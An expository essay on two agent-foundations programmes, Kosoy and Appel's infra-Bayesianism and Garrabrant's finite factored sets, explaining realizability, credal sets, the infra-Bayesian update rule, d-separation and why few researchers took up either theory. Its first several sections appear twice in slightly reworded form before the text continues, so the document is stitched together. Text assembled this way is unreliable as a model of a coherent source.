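# Infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets: how two mathematical programmes in AI alignment were received

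## What are the two programmes, and what makes research legible?

Infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets are two mathematical theories that grew out of research on AI alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as their builders and users intend. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of how an agent can learn and act when none of its hypotheses about the world is true. Finite factored sets, which Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2021, are a way to model time and causality and to infer temporal order from statistical data.

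Both theories belong to agent foundations, the search for mathematical accounts of agency, belief, goals and optimisation as groundwork for alignment. Researchers in the field ask what it would mean, in precise terms, for a machine to learn to pursue a goal in the real world. This question comes before the engineering problem of building such a machine.

### Agents inside the world they reason about

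Much of the motivation for both theories comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems that explains its subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, she can alter herself, and her decisions are part of the world she is reasoning about.

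Embedded agency is the problem of describing agents like Emmy, whereas most of the standard theory of rational action describes agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant divide the problem into four areas: how an embedded agent chooses, how it models a world larger than itself, how it can trust a successor more capable than it is, and how it keeps its parts from working against each other. Infra-Bayesianism starts from the second of these.

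### A Bayesian agent, and what happens when all its hypotheses are false

The usual model of an agent like Alexei is Bayesian. The agent begins with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence comes in. When it observes something, it updates by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats as the formal core of the view degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, together with a rule for revising them. An agent also needs a rule for acting, and the standard one is to take the action with the highest expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their current probabilities.

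Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads with probability either 2/3 or 1/3, and considers the two equally likely. After it sees one head, the probability that the coin favours heads rises to 2/3, and the probability of another head is 5/9. An even-money bet on heads now has an expected gain of 1/9 of the stake, so the agent takes it.

The most ambitious agent of this kind is AIXI, a theoretical construction by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating its observations, each with a weight that halves for every extra bit of program length. No computer program can implement AIXI itself, so its hypotheses do not include a world with AIXI in it.

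Realizability is the assumption that the agent's prior gives the true environment a nonzero probability. In the coin example, this assumption fails if the coin is fair, because both hypotheses are then false. Each head still doubles the odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin, and each tail halves them. A surplus of seven heads makes the agent more than 99 per cent sure that the coin is heads-heavy, and a surplus of seven tails makes it equally sure that the coin is tails-heavy. A fair coin tossed indefinitely produces both surpluses again and again, so the agent keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and in the other.

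Even without realizability, a Bayesian agent's total predictive loss, on a logarithmic scale, never exceeds that of any one of its hypotheses by more than an amount fixed by the prior. For the two coins, that amount is one bit. But this guarantees only that the agent will predict about as well as its best hypothesis, which may be a bad one, and it doesn't cover the agent's actions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known results on how well AIXI *acts* all assumed realizability. They add that without it, an agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated and its beliefs about cause and effect may be wrong.

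An embedded agent cannot simply assume realizability, meaning that one of its hypotheses describes the environment perfectly. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (the name under which Appel writes) and Kosoy argue that no such hypothesis is available when the environment is harder to compute than the learning algorithm. The real world is always harder to compute, because it contains the agent and may contain other agents that are more complex. They conclude that the realizable setting is "usually only a toy model". They replace the single probability distribution with a more general object, the infradistribution, and look for guarantees that hold in the worst case it allows.

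### Causal graphs and d-separation

Finite factored sets start instead from the theory of causal inference that the computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop. Its basic tool is the causal graph, a diagram that shows variables as points and direct influences as arrows, and in which following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas knob and the gas connection determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame and whether there is meat on the grill determine how well the meat cooks.

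D-separation is the rule for reading from such a graph which variables carry information about which others. Known variables d-separate two others when every path between the two is closed, whichever way the arrows on the path point. Knowing a variable usually closes the paths that run through it. A cook who already knows the height of the flame learns nothing more about the meat from the position of the knob, so the flame d-separates the knob from the meat.

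The one exception is what *Causal Diagrams*, a technical report from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), calls a collider, a variable that the path both enters and leaves through an arrowhead. A collider closes the path unless its value or the value of one of its effects is known. For example, whether the knob is on gives no information about whether the igniter works until somebody notices that the flame is out. Learning that the igniter works then makes it more likely that the knob is off.

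If two variables are d-separated in the graph, they are independent in every probability distribution that fits the graph. Pearl showed how to reason in the other direction, using the pattern of dependence and independence in the data to narrow down the graphs that could have produced it and sometimes to determine the direction of the arrows. This assumes that the pattern is not a coincidence. For instance, if two variables are independent but become dependent once a third is known, that suggests arrows running into the third.

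*Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of Garrabrant's talk on the theory, calls Pearl's approach the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein. But Garrabrant objected that Pearl's method needs a list of variables as well as the data, and that much of the work lies in having the right list. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons impeccably from a wrong division of the situation into variables. He proposed to start instead from a bare set of possibilities, allow every variable definable on it, and replace graphs with factorizations, which are ways of writing the set as a product of independent parts.

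Finite factored sets are less closely linked to embedded agency than infra-Bayesianism is. The link is at least partly through abstraction. An agent smaller than its world has to think in coarse concepts such as tables and chairs, and coarse variables are often completely determined by finer ones. Garrabrant argued that Pearl's method works poorly for variables related in this way.

### The authors and the dates

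Infra-Bayesianism is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at provable guarantees for learning agents. Kosoy and Appel say that Kosoy originated almost all the ideas and theorems in the first sequence of posts, and that Appel wrote everything up and filled out the proof sketches over five months of joint work. Garrabrant trained in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections, and took his doctorate at UCLA. He was a researcher at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) when Filan (2021) interviewed him about finite factored sets for the podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*.

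Four dates matter most for what follows:

- **26 August 2020.** Kosoy and Appel open the infra-Bayesianism sequence on LessWrong, a discussion forum where a good deal of alignment theory first appears. The main mathematical posts and five posts of proofs follow the next day.
- **23 May 2021.** Garrabrant and MIRI (2021) publish the transcript of his talk on finite factored sets, which MIRI recommends to most readers as the place to start.
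- **23 September 2021.** Garrabrant's paper appears on arXiv, the public server for research papers.
- **30 November 2021.** Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, extend their theory to hypotheses that describe the universe from outside and specify which computations it runs.

### Following, checking and judging

Legibility here means how easily a competent outsider can follow a piece of research, check whether it is correct, and judge whether it matters. Research can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

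The obvious difficulty with infra-Bayesianism is following it. The original sequence of posts warns at the outset of a "math textbook issue", because it introduces many new concepts that build on one another and can't be absorbed in one sitting. Its authors no longer recommend it to newcomers and point them to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. Under the post on physicalism, one reader complained of "a giant wall of math" and asked for beginner's material. Another felt they already grasped why the theory mattered and wanted only a gentle introduction to the mathematics. That second reader had formed a view of the theory's importance without being able to follow it, let alone check it. Presumably many people's opinions of technical work, favourable and unfavourable, form this way.

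By contrast, Garrabrant's paper contains a short proof that a set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization. The proof needs little more than school arithmetic. The sizes of a set's factors multiply to give the size of the set, and every factor must have a size greater than one. A set of five elements can therefore have only one factor, which has size five and distinguishes every element. A set of six elements can have either one factor of size six or two factors of sizes two and three, and it has 61 factorizations in total.

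Anyone can check the argument for prime numbers in a few minutes and be certain that it is right. But checking it doesn't show whether factorizations are a good model of time, or whether a good model of time would help make AI systems safe.

Garrabrant did hint at a reason to care. He found factorizations so natural that he was surprised the number of them for each size of set (1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 1, 61 and so on, starting from the empty set) was missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where mathematicians look up sequences that others have studied. This suggested to him that everyone had overlooked a basic idea. A sceptic could say that nobody had listed the sequence because nobody had needed it, and the proof doesn't show which explanation is right.

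Importance is harder to judge in agent foundations than in most of computer science, where an outsider who cannot follow a new algorithm can still see whether it works. Demski and Garrabrant say the answers they are looking for do not need to run on a computer; they want to understand something that will also be true of systems that do run. That is a respectable aim, and much of theoretical computer science shares it, but it leaves an outsider dependent on a chain of reasoning about what the theory is for. Garrabrant said at the start of his talk that he wants to reduce existential risk, and so to align advanced AI, and so to become less confused about agency and optimisation, and so to develop a theory of embedded agents, which leads him to "weird math and philosophy". To agree that the mathematics matters for the reason he gives, one has to accept every step, and no theorem about factored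 sets establishes any of them.

### Why so few people?

Few people have taken up either theory. LessWrong's index page *Infra-Bayesianism* listed 58 posts in April 2025, some of which barely touch on the subject, and Kosoy or Appel had written at least 20 of them. The forum's *Finite Factored Sets* page listed 29 posts in July 2026. Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote ten of those and Matthias G. Mayer wrote five, so two people account for about half. Appel, who worked on extending factored sets to the infinite case, also contributed. Posts on one forum are a rough measure, and they reflect discussion more than use, by which I mean proofs, experiments, software or plans that other people have built on the theory.

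## What are the two programmes, and what makes research legible?

Infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets are two mathematical theories that grew out of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of how an agent can learn and act when none of its hypotheses about the world is true. Finite factored sets, which Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2021, are a way of modelling time and causality, and of working out from statistical data what comes before what.

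Both theories belong to agent foundations, research that seeks mathematical accounts of agency, belief, goals and optimisation as groundwork for alignment. Researchers in the field try to define precisely what it would mean for a machine to learn to pursue a goal in the real world, a question that comes before the engineering problem of building one.

### Agents inside the world they reason about

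*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems, sets out much of the motivation for both theories. It explains the subject with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, she can alter herself, and her decisions are themselves facts about the world she is reasoning about.

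Embedded agency is the problem of describing agents like Emmy, while most of the standard theory of rational action describes agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant divide the problem into four areas: how an embedded agent chooses, how it models a world larger than itself, how it can trust a more capable successor, and how it keeps its parts from working against each other. Infra-Bayesianism starts from the second area, the problem of modelling the world.

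### A Bayesian agent, and what happens when all its hypotheses are false

The usual model of an agent like Alexei is Bayesian. The agent begins with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence comes in. When it observes something, it updates by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and a rule for revising them, as the formal core of the view. An agent also needs a rule for acting, and the standard one is to take the action with the highest expected reward, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their current probabilities.

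Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads with probability either 2/3 or 1/3, and considers the two equally likely. After seeing one head, the agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the coin being the one that favours heads, and 5/9 to the next flip landing heads. An even-money bet on heads now has an expected gain of 1/9 of the stake, so the agent takes it.

The most ambitious agent of this kind is AIXI, a theoretical construction by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating what it sees, each with a weight that halves for every extra bit of program length. AIXI is not computable, so no computer could run it, and its hypotheses do not include a world that contains AIXI.

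Realizability is the assumption that the agent's prior gives the true environment at least some probability. In the coin example, this assumption fails if the coin is actually fair, because both hypotheses are then false. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin, and each tail halves them. A surplus of seven heads makes the agent more than 99 per cent sure that the coin is heads-heavy, and a surplus of seven tails makes it equally sure that the coin is tails-heavy. If the tossing continues, a fair coin produces both surpluses again and again, so the agent keeps switching from near-certainty in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

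Even when none of its hypotheses is true, a Bayesian agent has some guarantee about its predictions. Its total predictive loss, on a logarithmic scale, exceeds that of any one hypothesis by at most an amount set by the prior, which is one bit for the two coins. The agent therefore predicts about as well as its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may be bad, and the guarantee does not cover the agent's actions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known results on how well AIXI acts all assumed realizability. They add that without realizability, an agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated and its beliefs about what causes what may be wrong.

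An embedded agent cannot justifiably assume that one of its hypotheses describes its environment perfectly. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Kosoy argue that if an environment is harder to compute than the learning algorithm, no hypothesis the algorithm can use describes that environment perfectly. The real world is bound to be harder to compute, because it contains the agent and may contain other agents that are even more complex. They conclude that the realizable setting is "usually only a toy model". They replace the single probability distribution with a more general object, the infradistribution, and look for guarantees that hold in the worst case it allows.

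### Causal graphs and d-separation

Finite factored sets start instead from the theory of causal inference, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop. The theory's basic tool is the causal graph, a diagram in which points represent variables, arrows represent direct influences, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The gas knob and the gas connection determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame and whether there is meat on the grill determine how well the meat cooks.

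A rule called d-separation shows which variables in such a graph carry information about which others. Known variables d-separate two others when every path between those two is closed, whichever way its arrows point. Knowing a variable usually closes the paths that run through it. A cook who already knows the height of the flame learns nothing more about the meat from the position of the knob, so the flame d-separates the knob from the meat.

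The one exception is a variable that the arrows on both sides of it along the path point into, which *Causal Diagrams*, a technical report from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), calls a collider. A collider closes the path as long as its value and the values of its effects are unknown. Knowing any of them opens the path. For example, the knob and the igniter both affect the flame but are independent of each other. Once somebody notices that the flame is out, learning that someone has pressed the igniter makes it more likely that the knob is off.

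If a graph d-separates two variables, they are independent in every probability distribution that fits the graph. Pearl's method works backwards from the pattern of dependence and independence in the data. Assuming the pattern is no accident, one can narrow down the graphs that could have produced it and sometimes determine the direction of the arrows. For instance, if two variables are independent but become dependent once a third is known, this suggests that arrows run into the third.

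In *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of his talk on the theory, Garrabrant called Pearl's approach the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein. He objected, however, that it needs a list of variables as well as the data, and that much of the work is in getting that list right. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from the wrong variables. Garrabrant proposed starting instead from a bare set of possibilities, allowing every variable that can be defined on it, and replacing graphs with factorizations, which are ways of writing the set as a product of independent parts.

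Finite factored sets are less closely linked to embedded agency than infra-Bayesianism is. The link comes at least partly from abstraction. An agent smaller than its world has to think in coarse terms such as tables and chairs, and coarse variables are often exact functions of finer ones. Garrabrant argued that Pearl's method works poorly with such variables.

### The authors and the dates

Brittany Gelb notes in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* that infra-Bayesianism developed from Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that aims at provable guarantees for learning agents. Kosoy and Appel worked together for five months on the first sequence of posts. By their own account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel filled out the proof sketches and wrote everything up. Garrabrant trained in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging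 finite collections, and took his doctorate at UCLA. He was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, when he discussed finite factored sets with Filan on the podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021).

Both programmes took shape within about fifteen months:

- 26 August 2020: Kosoy and Appel open the infra-Bayesianism sequence on LessWrong, a discussion forum where a good deal of alignment theory first appears. Two long mathematical posts and five posts of proofs follow the next day.
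- 23 May 2021: Garrabrant and MIRI (2021) publish the transcript of his talk on finite factored sets, which MIRI recommends to most readers as the place to start.
- 23 September 2021: Garrabrant's paper appears on arXiv, the public server for research papers.
- 30 November 2021: Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, extend their theory to hypotheses that describe the universe from outside and specify which computations it runs.

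### Following, checking and judging

Legibility is how easily a competent outsider can follow a piece of research, check that it is correct, and judge whether it matters. A piece of research can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The obvious difficulty with infra-Bayesianism is following it. The original sequence warned at the outset of a "math textbook issue", because it introduces many new concepts that build on one another and can't be absorbed in one sitting. Its developers no longer recommend it to newcomers and point them to Gelb's introduction instead. Under the post on physicalism, one reader complained of "a giant wall of math" and asked for beginner-level material. Another felt they already understood why the theory mattered and wanted only a gentle introduction to the mathematics. This reader had formed a view of the theory's importance without being able to follow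 it, let alone check it. Presumably many people form their opinions of technical work, favourable and unfavourable, in this way.

Garrabrant's paper contains a short proof that a set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization. The proof needs little more than school arithmetic. A factorization writes a set as a product of factors, whose sizes must all be greater than one and multiply to give the size of the set. A set of five elements can therefore have only one factor, which has size five and tells every element apart. A set of six elements can also be split as two times three, and it has 61 factorizations in total.

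Anyone can check the argument for prime numbers in a few minutes and be certain that it is right. But the argument does not show whether factorizations are a good model of time, or whether a good model of time would help make AI systems safe.

Garrabrant did hint at a reason to care. He found factorization such a natural notion that he was surprised the numbers of factorizations (1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 1, 61 and so on, starting with the empty set) were missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where mathematicians look up sequences that others have studied. The omission might mean that everyone had overlooked a basic idea. A sceptic could reply that nobody had listed the sequence because nobody had needed it, and the proof doesn't settle which explanation is right.

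Importance is harder to judge in agent foundations than in most of computer science. An outsider who cannot follow a new algorithm can still see whether it works, but Demski and Garrabrant say explicitly that the answers they want do not need to run on a computer. They want to understand something that will also be true of systems that do run. Much of theoretical computer science shares this respectable aim, but it leaves an outsider dependent on a chain of reasoning about what the theory is for. Garrabrant gave his own reasoning at the start of his talk. He wants to reduce existential risk, and so to align advanced AI. To do that, he wants to become less confused about agency and optimisation, and so to develop a theory of embedded agents, which leads him to what he described as "weird math and philosophy". To agree that the mathematics matters for the reason he gives, one has to accept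 every step, and no theorem about factored sets establishes any of them.

### Why so few people?

Few people have taken up either theory. In April 2025, LessWrong's index page *Infra-Bayesianism* listed 58 posts, some of which barely touch on the subject, and Kosoy or Appel had written at least 20 of them. LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* listed 29 posts in July 2026. Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote ten of those and Matthias G. Mayer wrote five, so two people account for about half. Appel, one of the other authors, wrote about extending factored sets to the infinite case. Posts on one forum are a rough measure, and they show discussion more than uptake, meaning proofs, experiments, software or plans that other people have built on the theory.

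A theory may have few users because it contains mistakes, or because it is sound but answers a question that nobody else needs answered. There may also be few readers who both know the mathematics and care about alignment. Publication on a forum, notation that its authors now describe as obsolete, and a shortage of time could also have limited its use. The reader who complained about the wall of mathematics thought they could probably learn the theory with enough hard work, but had too many other topics competing for their attention. More than one of these explanations may be true, and each would produce the same short list of users. Telling them apart takes other evidence, above all from the few people who worked through the mathematics and reported what they found.

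## How does infra-Bayesianism work, and what was it meant to deliver?

Infra-Bayesianism starts from a gap in what can be proved about Bayesian agents. Under realizability, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that an agent's predictions eventually match what happens, as long as the agent keeps to one policy. Without realizability, no comparable theorem covers the general case. Even for an agent that only predicts, the best result Diffractor and Kosoy could find assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning roughly that it settles into a fixed pattern of probabilities in the long run. Kosoy told Filan in March 2021 that this is too much to assume, because physical systems settle like that when they reach thermal equilibrium, and the interesting things happen before then.

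A false prior can be harmless, as Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows with coin tosses. An agent believes that a coin has a fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. After n tosses and h heads, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, the agent never learns the pattern, but its estimate approaches 1/2, the fixed bias that best predicts the tosses.

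Now suppose the tosses come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the four heads, the agent has seen five heads in seven tosses, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, but the next eight tosses are all tails. At the end of every later run, however much data it has seen, the agent is again about two-thirds confident of the side that is about to disappear, and each disappearance lasts twice as long as the one before.

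### Hypotheses that leave something open

Kosoy's remedy is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Her standard example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is zero, while the odd-numbered bits may follow a rule that no computer could work out. A single probability distribution cannot express only that the even-numbered bits are zero, because it must also assign probabilities to the odd-numbered ones. Averaging many distributions doesn't help, since the result is another single distribution. Kosoy told Filan that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because they can only work with hypotheses simple enough for them to compute.

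The infra-Bayesian hypothesis for this example is the set of all distributions that make the even-numbered bits zero with certainty. It is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. With only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval. Someone who knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.45 has a credal set with one distribution for each number in that range. The uncertainty about which member is right is Knightian, so the agent attaches no probabilities to the members.

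Without those probabilities, the agent cannot average over the set, so it values a payoff f by the worst member:

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in the set, of the expected value of f under P.

With the coin above, a ticket that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.3, and a ticket that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.55. Together the tickets always pay 1, so the pair is worth 1, although the separate values sum to only 0.85. Unlike ordinary expected values, worst-case values need not add up, because one ticket can pay when the other doesn't.

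Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for the imaginary opponent who picks the worst member. The agent doesn't have to believe that Murphy exists. Its worst-case result is a minimum, and it will do better if the world is more favourable than Murphy's choice.

This caution can prevent losses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which a very good predictor, Omega, asks a player one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. The player can answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or decline. Bob is a Bayesian with a single joint distribution over the answers and over which question Omega will ask, and he assumes that his reply does not influence either. Whichever question he is asked, he must give one of the two answers a probability of at least 1/2, so he expects to gain at least five cents on average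 by betting. But Omega foresees Bob's replies and asks a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian whose credal set contains all the distributions that Bob might have chosen. Whatever replies she plans, the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks a question that she will get wrong whenever there is one. Her worst-case expected value from betting is therefore negative, so she declines.

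### A prior over many credal sets

An agent with one enormous credal set would be useless, because it would expect disaster from every plan. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by holding many hypotheses, each a credal set, and giving each an ordinary prior probability. To value a plan, the agent finds the worst case within each hypothesis and averages these worst cases using the prior.

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 0.4 and a ticket that pays 1 if the next even-numbered toss is heads. It assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that even-numbered tosses always land heads, 1/4 to the hypothesis that they always land tails, and 1/4 to the hypothesis that anything may happen. The ticket is worth 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the other two, which averages to 0.5, so the agent takes it. An agent that held only the "anything may happen" hypothesis would value the ticket at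 0 and take the 0.4.

A hypothesis can limit the probability of events such as a stroke or a falling roof tile, and an infra-Bayesian agent that learns this hypothesis can plan accordingly. This answers the worry that such an agent could never leave the house for fear of them. The agent assumes the worst only about matters that its hypotheses leave open. How cautious it is therefore depends on which hypotheses its designer gave it, which the general theory doesn't specify.

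An agent that acts needs slightly more complicated hypotheses, because what it sees depends on what it does. Each hypothesis is a function that takes a policy and returns a set of probability distributions over histories of actions and observations. A policy is a complete plan of what to do after any such history. Diffractor and Kosoy first tried plain sets of environments, but found that two different sets could be impossible to tell apart under any policy, so they switched to a description without this redundancy.

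### Updating without forgetting the other branch

The hardest part of the theory is how the agent should update when it learns something. The obvious rule, updating each distribution in the credal set separately by Bayes' theorem, can make the agent abandon a good plan without any reason it would have accepted beforehand.

Suppose an agent considers two distributions possible, P1 and P2. Under both, a signal L appears with probability 0.5. If L appears, the agent chooses between act A, which gives a reward of 1 under P1 and 0 under P2, and act B, which gives 0.6 under both. If L does not appear, the agent has no choice to make and receives 0 under P1 and 1 under P2.

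| | Value under P1 | Value under P2 | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal: plan A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Before the signal: plan B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| After L, separate updates: A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After L, separate updates: B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After L, infra-Bayesian update: A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After L, infra-Bayesian update: B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Before the agent sees whether L appears, A is the better plan. P1 is the dangerous case because the agent gets nothing if L doesn't appear, and A does well under P1. With separate updates, the agent ignores this once it sees L. It considers only that A might now yield nothing, and switches to B. It has learned nothing surprising, since it knew all along that L might appear.

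The infra-Bayesian update keeps two extra numbers for each distribution, so each member of the set becomes a pair (λμ, b). μ is the distribution updated in the usual way, λ is a scale factor reflecting how probable L was, and b is the expected payoff from the branch that L ruled out. The value of a payoff f under that member is λμ(f) + b. In the example, λ is 0.5 for both distributions. For P1, b is 0.5 × 0 = 0, and for P2, b is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Act A is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 under P1 and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 under P2. Act B is worth 0.3 under P1 and 0.8 under P2. These values are the same as before the signal, so the agent sticks to A.

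Finally, the agent rescales the values so that, after L, a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1. Here that means dividing by 0.5, which gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0.6. The agent rescales every act in the same way, so their order can't change.

Diffractor and Kosoy motivated the rule with a similar case in which separate updates produce a tie. An agent sees how a fair coin lands, then calls heads or tails. In one environment, it earns 1 if its call matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 for either call if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for calling tails and 0 for calling heads. The best plan is always to call tails, which guarantees at least 0.5 on average, whereas calling what the coin shows guarantees only 0.25. But once the coin lands heads, an agent that updates the environments separately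 becomes indifferent, because the worst case is 0 for either call.

The drawback of keeping plans stable is that beliefs no longer stay separate from values, as they do in Bayesian theory. Kosoy explained to Filan that the update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in the branches that did not happen. Suppose that, in the example with the signal, the payoff without L were 0 under both distributions. Then b would be 0 for both, and the agent would prefer B both before and after the signal. So two agents can start from the same probabilities, see the same signal, and end up with different beliefs because their payoffs differed in the branches that did not happen.

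One could also object that the payoff without L is out of reach once L has appeared, so a sensible agent should take the certain 0.6. The reply is that an agent who reasons this way would give up some payoff in advance to prevent itself from making that choice later. One of Kosoy and Appel's starting conditions was dynamic consistency, which requires that an agent still want to carry out its best plan as events unfold. Someone who doesn't accept that condition has much less reason to want the rest of the theory.

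### Infradistributions

An infradistribution is essentially a closed convex set of pairs (λμ, b), and the agent evaluates its options by the worst pair. Kosoy and Appel call an infradistribution "crisp" if every λ is 1 and every b is 0, which makes it an ordinary credal set. Updating a crisp infradistribution usually produces one that isn't crisp, as in the example above, so credal sets alone were not enough for them.

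The full definition also requires an infradistribution, like an updated set, to give a guaranteed payoff of 0 the value 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 the value 1. It must contain every pair that can be added without changing the worst case for any payoff, so that two sets that give every payoff the same value count as one object. For technical reasons, the original version lets μ take negative values, provided that b is large enough to make up for them. Diffractor and Kosoy compare these to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear during a calculation but not in its result.

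An infradistribution can also be described as a function that assigns values to payoffs, which Kosoy finds more elegant. An ordinary probability distribution takes in a payoff function and returns its expected value. It is linear, so the value of a mixture of two payoffs is the mixture of their values. An infradistribution also returns a number for each payoff function, but in place of linearity it has two weaker properties. It is monotone, meaning that a payoff that is never lower can't be worth less, and concave, meaning that a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the mixture of their values. For example, a mixture of half of each coin ticket pays a certain 0.5, while the average of the tickets' separate values is 0.425. Legendre–Fenchel duality, a theorem from convex analysis, lets one translate between the sets of pairs and the concave functions, given some conditions on continuity.

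The update rule is short in this second language. If g is the payoff that the agent would have received without L, then the value of f after L is

[V(f if L, g if not) − V(0 if L, g if not)] / [V(1 if L, g if not) − V(0 if L, g if not)].

When V is an ordinary expected value, g cancels out and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. But g generally remains when V is only concave, so the unvisited branch still affects the result.

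### How much of this was new?

Sets of probability distributions are much older than infra-Bayesianism. The statistician Peter Walley treated them systematically in his 1991 book on imprecise probability, including worst-case expected values and the betting behaviour that goes with them. In cases such as the signal example, his standard way of updating amounts to updating each distribution separately, which is the rule that makes the agent switch from A to B. Kosoy told Filan that she built on imprecise probability, though she had read little about it when she had the idea. She said the main novelty was connecting it with reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn from reward.

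In 2020, Kosoy and Appel counted the extra terms and the consistent update among the things they had found nowhere else. But Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes the update rule as equivalent to one from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in different mathematical language. The rule was therefore a rediscovery, which should make an outsider somewhat more confident that it is sound and somewhat less impressed by it as an invention.

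The other close relative is the robust Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. In the robust version, the planner knows only that these probabilities lie in some set, and looks for the policy with the best worst case. The usual formulation lets the opponent choose separately in every state. This makes planning tractable and keeps later choices consistent with the plan, but it ignores how the probabilities in different states are linked. If Murphy could choose separately for each branch of the signal example, he would combine the bad outcome after L with the bad outcome without it. Plan A would then guarantee 0 and plan B would guarantee 0.3. The agent would consistently choose B, before and after the signal, but would accept a guarantee of 0.3 when 0.5 was available. Infra-Bayesian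 agents can take the link between branches into account and still choose consistently.

Basic robust planning also starts from a single set of possibilities specified in advance. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many sets and tries to learn which apply. Its hypotheses need not assume that it can see the state of the world. Economists had also studied learning with sets of distributions. Kosoy and Appel's contribution was to combine partial hypotheses, consistent updates, and the kind of guarantee that learning theorists want for agents that act.

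Others have used credal sets in machine learning for different purposes. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) addresses models used on data that differs from their training data. It proposes inferring a credal set from several training sets, and derives bounds on a model's error both with and without realizability. Kosoy and Appel were instead interested in agents whose actions change what they see next.

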